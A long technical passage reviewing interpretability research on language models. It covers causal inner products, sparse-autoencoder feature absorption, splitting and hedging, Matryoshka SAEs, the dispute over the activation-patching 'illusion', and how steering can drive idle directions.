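The reading direction r fails this test whenever r · r′ is not zero. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary inner product with a causal inner product, rᵀMr′, choosing the matrix M so that the result is zero for every pair of separable concepts. The writing direction d = Mr then passes the test for all of these pairs. In coordinates where the causal inner product becomes the ordinary one, r and d are the same vector.

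They set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which requires several assumptions:

- Each concept has two values, and the next word alone reveals which one holds.
- There are enough mutually separable concepts for their directions to span the whole space.
- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the scores for two separable concepts are uncorrelated.
- Among the matrices that satisfy these conditions, the simplest is acceptable. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for picking a unique one.

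In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, word pairs for the same concept shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish reading direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male–female reading direction did not. Adding the male–female writing direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", without changing the relative probability of "king" and "King".

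*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this inner product makes almost everything look perpendicular. It found much the same geometry for random categories, one of which contained "toaster" and "penguin", and for the word vectors of an untrained model. Words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. The finding that separable concepts are perpendicular is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The "king" and "queen" results are better evidence because they measure changes in the model's output. The paper also notes that concepts such as truthfulness have no obvious one-word pairs.

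Park and colleagues make no claim about the activations of intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, so their theory doesn't conflict with what Sadeghi and Becker found there. It also doesn't support treating any good probe as a steering vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a substantial share of papers justify probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors alike by assuming that models represent concepts linearly. Even where that assumption holds, r still has to be converted to Mr.

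### Encoders read and decoders write

A sparse autoencoder uses the encoder weights wᵢ to read a feature and the decoder direction dᵢ to write it. Applying Haufe and colleagues' distinction, Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect encoder weights to represent a concept cleanly, and treat the decoder direction as the more natural representation.

The two vectors can differ even without noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with directions for "cat" and "happy" that are not perpendicular. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe along (1, 0) would also respond to happy texts without cats. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it detects cats without interference from "happy". But a push of length 1 along this probe adds 1.25 units of "cat" and removes 0.75 units of "happy". Sparse autoencoders have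 far more features than the activation has dimensions, so many encoders must subtract overlapping features in this way. A low cosine between wᵢ and dᵢ is therefore not a sign of a bad feature.

Training does connect the two vectors. With everything else held fixed, the unit direction that minimises the reconstruction error is

dᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ(h)(h − rest)

where "rest" is what the decoder's offset and the other features contribute to the reconstruction. This closely resembles the formula for a pattern, with the feature's activation as the filter's output. It means that the decoder learns whatever reliably accompanies the feature's firing and that the other features leave unexplained.

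A feature might fire on the word "recipe" at the top of web pages, while its decoder direction also makes an ingredient list more likely. The label "the word recipe" would correctly describe the encoder, but steering might produce quantities of flour and butter. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". Sadeghi and Becker didn't test sparse autoencoder features, so their percentages don't show how large this gap usually is.

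Detection and steering can even have opposite signs. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) studies attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. For some heads whose activations detect a concept well, adding the steering vector changed later heads as though the concept were absent. A researcher who saw only the detection result would steer these heads in the wrong direction.

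The same label can be correct for two different directions, because a model may write a concept along one and read it along the other. In the example with correlated noise, earlier layers could write the concept along (1, 0), and later layers could read it along (1, 2), 63 degrees away, to cancel the noise. However, a good detector at (1, 2) would not establish that the model reads the concept there, because a researcher's probe may differ from the filter that the later layers use.

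## How feature absorption and splitting make labels wrong while steering still works

The encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can stop matching when one concept includes another. For example, "short" starts with S, and an SAE that has learned both "short" and "starts with S" tends to have a feature that fires on S-words in general but not on "short". Anyone who reads the passages that activate this feature most strongly will label it "starts with S". That label is wrong about "short", but steering along the feature's decoder direction works just as well as if the label were right. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the penalty that makes SAEs sparse.

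### Why training silences the general feature

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit direction p and "the word short" along a unit direction c, perpendicular to p. If we ignore everything else, the activation is p on most S-words and p + c on "short". The obvious SAE has an S feature with decoder direction p and a "short" feature with decoder direction c. On "short", both features have activation 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

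A cheaper SAE gives the "short" feature the decoder direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. Firing alone at √2, this feature rebuilds the whole activation:

√2 · (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The penalty is now only 1.41λ. The S feature has to stay silent on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice. An encoder with weights p − c achieves this:

(p − c) · p = 1 on other S-words

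(p − c) · (p + c) = 0 on "short"

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the penalty separates them, and it favours the one with the silent S feature.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version with a parameter δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The S feature has encoder p − δc and decoder p. The "short" feature has encoder c and decoder c + δp. On "short", they fire at 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

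(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. If "short" occurs with probability P₁₁ and other S-words with probability P₁₀, the average sum of the two activations is

P₁₁(2 − δ) + P₁₀

Its derivative with respect to δ is −P₁₁. As long as "short" occurs at all, more absorption means a lower loss.

The penalty in the proof depends on activations but not on the length of the decoder vector c + δp, which grows to 1.41 as δ rises. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so that an SAE can't lower its penalty by using small activations and long vectors. With this weighting, the penalty on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises, so the conclusion holds.

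The proof compares SAEs within one family and doesn't show that training will find the absorbed one. Training did find it in a toy model with four concepts, one of which occurred only alongside another. Absorption can also occur when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both concepts, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. They also found absorption in an SAE that has no sparsity penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, since absorption frees one of those places for another feature.

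### What the algebra implies for steering

The effect of adding αp does not depend on the S feature's encoder. If the later layers turn p into words that start with S, the feature steers towards those words equally well with or without absorption. With absorption, the label still describes the direction's effect correctly, but it is wrong about where the feature fires. The usual labelling procedure and precision scores don't reveal this error, because they use only passages on which the feature fires. Finding it requires a test of recall on S-words, including "short".

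The "short" feature's label correctly describes when the feature fires but is a poor guide to what steering with it does. The feature's direction is (p + c)/√2, so a push of length α moves the activation by 0.71α along each of p and c. Steering should therefore favour S-words in general. A researcher who saw only the steered text might label the feature "starts with S", although it fires on only one word.

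Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the S feature on "short" changes nothing because the feature was already inactive. The first-letter direction p is still present, but the SAE represents it through another feature, so the ablation result doesn't show that the model spells "short" without p.

The cosine is 0.71 only when p and c contribute equally to the activation. If the word's own content is k times as long as the first-letter part, the activation is p + kc. The cosine between the absorbing feature and p is then 1/√(1 + k²), and absorption reduces the penalty by 1 + k − √(1 + k²), in units of λ. For k = 1, the reduction is 0.59. For k = 8, it is 0.94, almost the S feature's entire penalty, while the cosine is only 0.12. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty most when the absorbing feature's direction is least aligned with the general concept.

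### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested first letters because the correct answer is always clear. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word. They used public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and trained their own on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. For each letter, they also trained a probe on the activations at the word's token and looked for the SAE feature whose encoder was closest in direction to the probe.

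None of the Gemma Scope SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a clear "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though both the probe and the model correctly identify that word's first letter. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction. These numbers are close to those in the k = 8 example above.

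The researchers then ablated the active features one at a time. On "short", ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other feature. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the probe direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, so the feature's small component along the probe was responsible for the model's answer. This is evidence that the model uses that component, because the feature was active at its natural strength on an ordinary word.

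To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find the features that together detect a letter, adding one at a time for as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the correct letter's score relative to the average of the other letters.
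4. Record an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested had some absorption. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, differed greatly from letter to letter, and followed no obvious pattern across layers. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the procedure misses cases where several features share the absorption or where the general feature still fires weakly. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

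SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, avoids that last problem. It measures how much each feature contributes along the probe direction instead of using ablation (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Using SAEBench, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 40 active features per token, which is high enough to make absorption a routine property of that SAE.

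Chanin and colleagues also used the letter features to change the model's answer. They set the feature for the true first letter to zero and the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words with that letter. On average, edits using the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9 changed the answer substantially, but it changed fully for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing an inactive feature leaves the old letter in place. They do not report whether the words that resisted were the absorbed ones.

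| Effect | Status |
|---|---|
| The general feature is silent on some of its cases | Measured in many SAEs |
| The specific feature carries the general concept | Measured by cosine and ablation |
| Setting the general feature changes which letter the model names | Measured, with mixed success |
| Steering is equally strong with and without absorption | Follows from the algebra |
| Pushing the "short" feature favours other S-words | Follows from the algebra |

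The last two rows also depend on the assumption that p affects which words the model writes. In the experiments, the model named the first letter of a word it had just read. A direction can determine the answer in that task and have little influence on word choice in a story. In the gradient condition, g · p could be large for the answer "S" and close to zero for S-words in general.

### Splitting and the San Francisco feature

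Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature, while feature splitting replaces it with several narrower ones. The "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE split into two features in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. The narrower features represented more specific concepts, and their directions were close to that of the original feature.

Simple geometry shows why steering with the broad feature or a narrow one can lead to the same topic. Let s be what all eleven narrow features have in common and let v₁ to v₁₁ be what is specific to each. Assume that these are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Each narrow feature has the direction

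dᵢ = (s + vᵢ)/√2

and the broad feature points along the average of the eleven. The broad direction has a cosine of 0.96 with s, and each narrow one has a cosine of 0.71. A push along any narrow direction therefore moves the activation about 74% as far along s as an equally long push along the broad one. If s is what makes the later layers produce text about San Francisco, all twelve directions are topic levers for San Francisco.

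The equal lengths are an assumption, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a label can be too broad and still pass a steering test. Suppose that one of the eleven features fires only on the city's hills, and that the passages that activate it most strongly all happen to name the city. A labeller writes "San Francisco", the steered text is about San Francisco, and a judge who checks for that topic accepts the label. The error would show up only if someone compared the specific content, such as how often steep streets appear, with what the other ten features produce. The bridge feature comes from the same SAE, so clamping it may also have pushed Claude along any direction it shares with neighbouring San Francisco features, although Claude's output named the bridge in particular.

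Splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Both are easy to recognise, and together they detect the letter much better than either does alone. Splitting is more of a problem when the general feature disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, even though the model may use the general category. Each narrow label then correctly describes when its feature fires, but the feature's direction also contains the general punctuation category, so steering with the comma feature could make other punctuation marks more likely too.

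Absorption and splitting can affect the same concept. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. If someone copied the label "female words" from the smaller SAE to the larger one, it would be wrong for "Lily", one of the most common names in the stories.

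A split also does not show that the model itself makes the same distinctions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points around a circle, a single curved feature with no natural divisions. Adding more SAE features still reduced the loss slightly, because each could cover a shorter arc. A labeller would find a distinct set of inputs for each arc and might name each one separately, although the boundaries come from the SAE.

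### No canonical set of features

Wider SAEs might solve these problems if they converged on the model's true concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. The paper calls a set of features canonical if the set is unique, complete and made up of parts that can't be broken down further.

One test of completeness is to insert features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it improves, the larger SAE has found something the smaller one lacked, and if it gets worse, the two SAEs already overlapped there. The effect depended largely on how similar the inserted feature's decoder direction was to the nearest one in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, the cutoff was a cosine of 0.7. Of 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these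 fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it.

Claude's SAEs also lack features for some concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near "San Francisco" in the two larger SAEs but nothing similar in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. They estimate that an SAE needs about a billion working features to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. When a concept has no feature of its own, an activation can still specify it through a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

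Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether features can be broken down. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The capital-E part looks like a result of absorption. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. The study also covers only two language models, and none of its SAEs is as large as the ones for Claude.

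If the breakdown is roughly right, steering along the Einstein direction also pushes the model towards science, fame and Germany. Text about a German physicist would then fit the labels "Albert Einstein", "German scientists" and "famous physicists" about equally well. The inputs that activate the feature would favour the Einstein label, but the steered text would do little to show which of the three is right.

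The sparsity penalty can also combine independent concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one has to fire at a time. The "blue square" feature fires on blue squares, and steering with it should produce blue squares. But the model may represent only "blue" and "square", and not the pair separately. If so, the label's use claim is false even though its detection and steering claims are true.

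Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for the opposite outcome, in which a general concept and its special cases merge into one shared feature. Suppose that k special cases are active at once, each with a specific part of length α, and that the penalty is λ for every active feature. Separate features cost λk. One shared feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

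λ > α²k/(k − 1)

On synthetic data, this formula predicted the threshold to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. With α = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.375. Depending on which side of that value a researcher sets λ, the same activations yield either one "fruit" feature or separate features for apples, bananas and pears.

### Hedging and the wrong sparsity setting

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features for all the concepts mixes correlated concepts into the features it has.

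Their simplest example is an SAE with a single feature. The general concept p is present 25% of the time, and the specific concept c accompanies it in a fifth of those cases. The activation is therefore p in 20% of cases, p + c in 5%, and zero otherwise. Let the encoder and decoder share one direction at an angle θ from p towards c. With no sparsity penalty, the average reconstruction error is

0.30 − 0.20 cos²θ − 0.05(cos θ + sin θ)²

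A feature that represents p alone has θ = 0 and an error of 0.050. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where the feature contains 0.24 times as much c as p. The trained SAE's feature contained about a quarter as much c as p, as this calculation predicts. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because adding some of c doesn't make the feature fire more often.

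| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Concepts with their own feature | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general feature | Its encoder gains gaps | Its encoder and decoder both gain a second concept |
| Concepts affected | One includes the other | Any correlated pair |
| Gets worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |

Hedging mixes other concepts into the decoder itself. Steering with a hedged feature still pushes the model towards the concept in its label, but also towards concepts that often occur with it in ordinary text, which will look natural in the output. If two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other, so steering with it pushes the model away from the other concept.

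To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along the new ones as each concept moves to its own feature. The shift was larger than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, and much larger at 4,096 and below. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which often appears in such links. Before the addition, steering along the "rel" direction would also have pushed the model towards style sheets, which the feature's label doesn't mention.

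An SAE that is wide enough can make the same mistake if it has too few active features per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a toy model with 50 concepts, about 11 of them present at a time. An SAE that could use 11 features on average recovered all the concepts. An SAE that could use only 5 learned mixtures of concepts instead, with a reconstruction error of 2.73. Under the same limit, an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct directions, and the paper proves that this happens whenever the limit is below the true average number of concepts present. With five concepts and two present on average, even a limit of 1.8 caused mixing.

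In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure of mixing rose sharply below about 200 active features per token, and performance on more than 100 detection tasks peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs, even for large models, have fewer than 100 active features per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain disappointing results from steering with SAE features. Steering along one mixed feature could push the model to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish in the same token, a combination that never occurs in training. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by steering.

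One setting probably doesn't suit every concept, either. In the earlier first-letter experiments, the best letter features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 100 active features, and the best setting differed between letters. Those experiments used different SAEs and a narrower task, so they don't contradict the figure of 200. At 750 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some features and too low for others.

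### Training methods that reduce these faults

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues. Its first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on through five levels up to 65,536. General concepts tend to appear in the early levels because they are useful on many inputs.

The example with p and c shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the S feature is in the inner level and the "short" feature is outside it. If the S feature fires on "short", the inner level has an error of 1, because only c is missing. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. The errors and penalties over both levels add up to 1 + 3λ without absorption and 2 + 1.41λ with it. Absorption therefore lowers the total only if λ is above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so for any positive λ.

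Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active features per token:

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train, but it also isolated concepts better. Removing the features for one class did less harm to the detection of other classes. Scores for automatic labels were about the same for both designs, even though the absorption rates differed by a factor of almost ten, so those scores evidently do not reflect the gaps that absorption leaves.

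Matryoshka SAEs have another drawback. Chanin and colleagues found that they hedge more, because each inner level is in effect a narrow SAE. Bussmann and colleagues used an innermost level of 2,048 features, which is in the range where hedging was most severe. When one concept includes another, however, absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner levels less weight so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved detection, splitting and one of two tests of concept isolation. Scores on the other isolation test were better with larger weights. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why, and they don't expect any single weight to suit all features.

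These comparisons cover detecting and removing concepts, and the algebra suggests that steering would be a poor test of whether the repair worked. In the example with p and c, the S feature has the decoder direction p in both the ordinary SAE and the Matryoshka SAE, so adding αp to the same prompt changes the model's output probabilities in the same way, even though the label "starts with S" is true only of the Matryoshka SAE's feature.

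## Steering through pathways the model does not normally use

An absorbed feature steers well because its decoder direction is right, even though its encoder has gaps. Steering can also succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use for the topic at all, if the push switches on part of the network that ordinary text leaves idle. Researchers first worked out how this happens for activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with the value it has on another input. If h is the activation on one input and h′ the activation on another, patching along a direction d gives

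h + (h′ · d − h · d)d

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the output can then change as though the second input had been there, even when d does not carry what differs between the two inputs.

### Dormant and disconnected directions

The mistake involves two kinds of direction. Activations vary with the concept along a disconnected direction, but changing them along it never alters the output. On real inputs, activations hardly vary along a dormant direction, though pushing them along it would alter the output. Activation patching doesn't work along either direction alone, because the disconnected direction has no effect on the output and there is almost no difference to copy along the dormant one.

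The sum of the two can work. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose that we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| Patching direction | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
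| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), carries the signal | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Along the sum, the two activations differ by 4/√2, entirely because of the first number. Patching adds this difference along the whole direction, so it adds (2, 2, 0). The second number becomes 2, a value it never has on any input, and contributes the missing 4 to the output. From the outputs alone, we couldn't tell the last two rows apart.

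### The experiments with GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, which can predict who receives something in an unfinished sentence. If Mary and John go to a store and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

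The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They trained one direction in the MLP's internal activation, which has 3,072 numbers, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP multiplies its internal activation by a matrix to get 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation are disconnected from the MLP's output. The researchers could therefore split the direction learned in the MLP exactly into a disconnected part and a connected remainder.

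They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows what percentage of the correct name's lead in score each patch removed. At 100%, the two names score equally on average.

| What the patch copied | Lead removed | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
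| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, but copying only one direction of it removed almost half of that lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on its own. By contrast, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the name-copying heads don't read.

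Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, places and wording. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP behaved the same way. It removed 62% of the lead, but only 17% once the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and repeated the search, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The original direction therefore reflects the MLP's position in the network more than what the MLP has learned.

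Makelov and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 XL replace one answer with another in 40 pairs of facts, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Patching along a learned direction in the MLP activations often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

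Makelov and colleagues connect this with ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate the edits by intervening along a single direction. Without the direction's disconnected part, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

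### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, object to both the test and the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test to the toy network's direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect, so judged by this loss, the test wrongly rejects the direction.

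The 80% result depends on not rescaling the remainder to length one. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line that the remainder spans. When the remainder is rescaled to length one, it gives the full 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this toy network. This supports the objection in a different form. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that rotating the toy's hidden layer makes the illusory direction act as the signal. For real models, they rely on the boundaries between components such as MLPs and attention heads, which such a rotation would have to cross.

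Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result is too weak to need explaining, because the patch changed only 4.2% of predictions. They note that a patch can halve the lead without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but the correct name in these experiments started with odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the lead would cut those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component when several contribute to the answer.

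Wu and colleagues' criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only switch the model's output to the other answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. They would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

Makelov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the MLP contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. In the toy example, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. They can't rule this reading out for GPT-2 but find it unlikely, because their argument implies that such a pair exists in nearly every MLP between two components exchanging a signal, whatever the MLP's weights. The result with random weights supports them, because a random MLP has no learned structure.

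Both sides agree that DAS can find the name-order signal in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because everything the earlier layers computed for a token has to pass through that token's residual stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. As further checks on their residual-stream direction, they found that it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, and that only the heads known to produce the signal write to it differently for the two name orders.

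### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even this validated direction has a surprising property. It removed 140.7% of the lead, whereas copying the whole residual stream removed only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole that contains it. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output measure. To first order, patching along d changes the output by

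(g · d)(d · Δ)

If we add up the effects of copying each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions, we get g · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

In their example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Copying everything and patching along Δ both have an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.21. This is because it moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction as well would undo this movement, contributing an effect of −0.21. If we change g to (0, 1), copying everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the patching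 illusion again, where Δ is the disconnected direction and g is the dormant one. The same geometry makes the effect modestly too large when the angle between Δ and g is small, and produces an effect at a right angle even though copying everything has none.

The training objective determines how much of this excess appears. DAS usually keeps rewarding a higher probability of the desired answer, so it tends to find directions between Δ and g. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as swapping the input. The learned direction had a larger effect than the swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with a median ratio of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the swap's effect instead of maximising its own, the median difference was 3.0%.

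In six small models, patching only the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the input. Much of the extra effect came from later tokens attending more to the patched token. In one film review, copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" had 9% of the full effect, while patching the learned direction had 86%. When the researchers held attention fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%.

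A larger effect is therefore neither stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept nor evidence against it. In GPT-2, the heads that write to the residual-stream direction are still evidence for it, although its extra 17 percentage points add none. The problem is much smaller for directions that nobody trained to change the output. Summed over locations, plain differences of averages had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering, and warn that their numbers don't carry over.

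### Steering can drive an idle direction directly

In patching, two real inputs determine the size of the change along d, which is d · Δ. In steering, the experimenter chooses that size, α, so the first-order effect becomes α(g · d), as in the gradient condition. Steering along a dormant direction can therefore change the output without a disconnected partner. In the toy network, adding 2 along the dormant direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 2, 1) and raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the same direction did nothing because no input produced a 2 there.

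A direction that the model does not use on real text can still change the topic of its output when steered on its own. Intervening in the residual stream does not prevent this. Because the residual stream is a bottleneck, signals cannot bypass the place where a researcher patches, but steering can still put a value there that no text produces.

Most sparse autoencoder features fire on some text, so their directions are rarely completely idle, but a direction may still be idle for the topic in the feature's label. The hypothetical "lighthouses" feature fires on page footers, and its direction might hardly vary between passages with and without lighthouses. Patching its value from one passage to the other would then do almost nothing, while clamping the feature could fill the output with lighthouses.

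### Why strong pushes make this more likely

Units in later layers typically stay nearly inactive until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a unit's input direction has a cosine of 0.1 with d, and its input must rise by 3 before it activates. A push of 5 along d, which is within the natural range, raises the input by only 0.5, but a push of 50 raises it by 5 and activates the unit. Many units overlap slightly with any given direction, so clamping a feature at ten times its maximum can activate some that the feature would never activate in ordinary text. Normalisation, though, limits how large these inputs can grow.

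Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with three such units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

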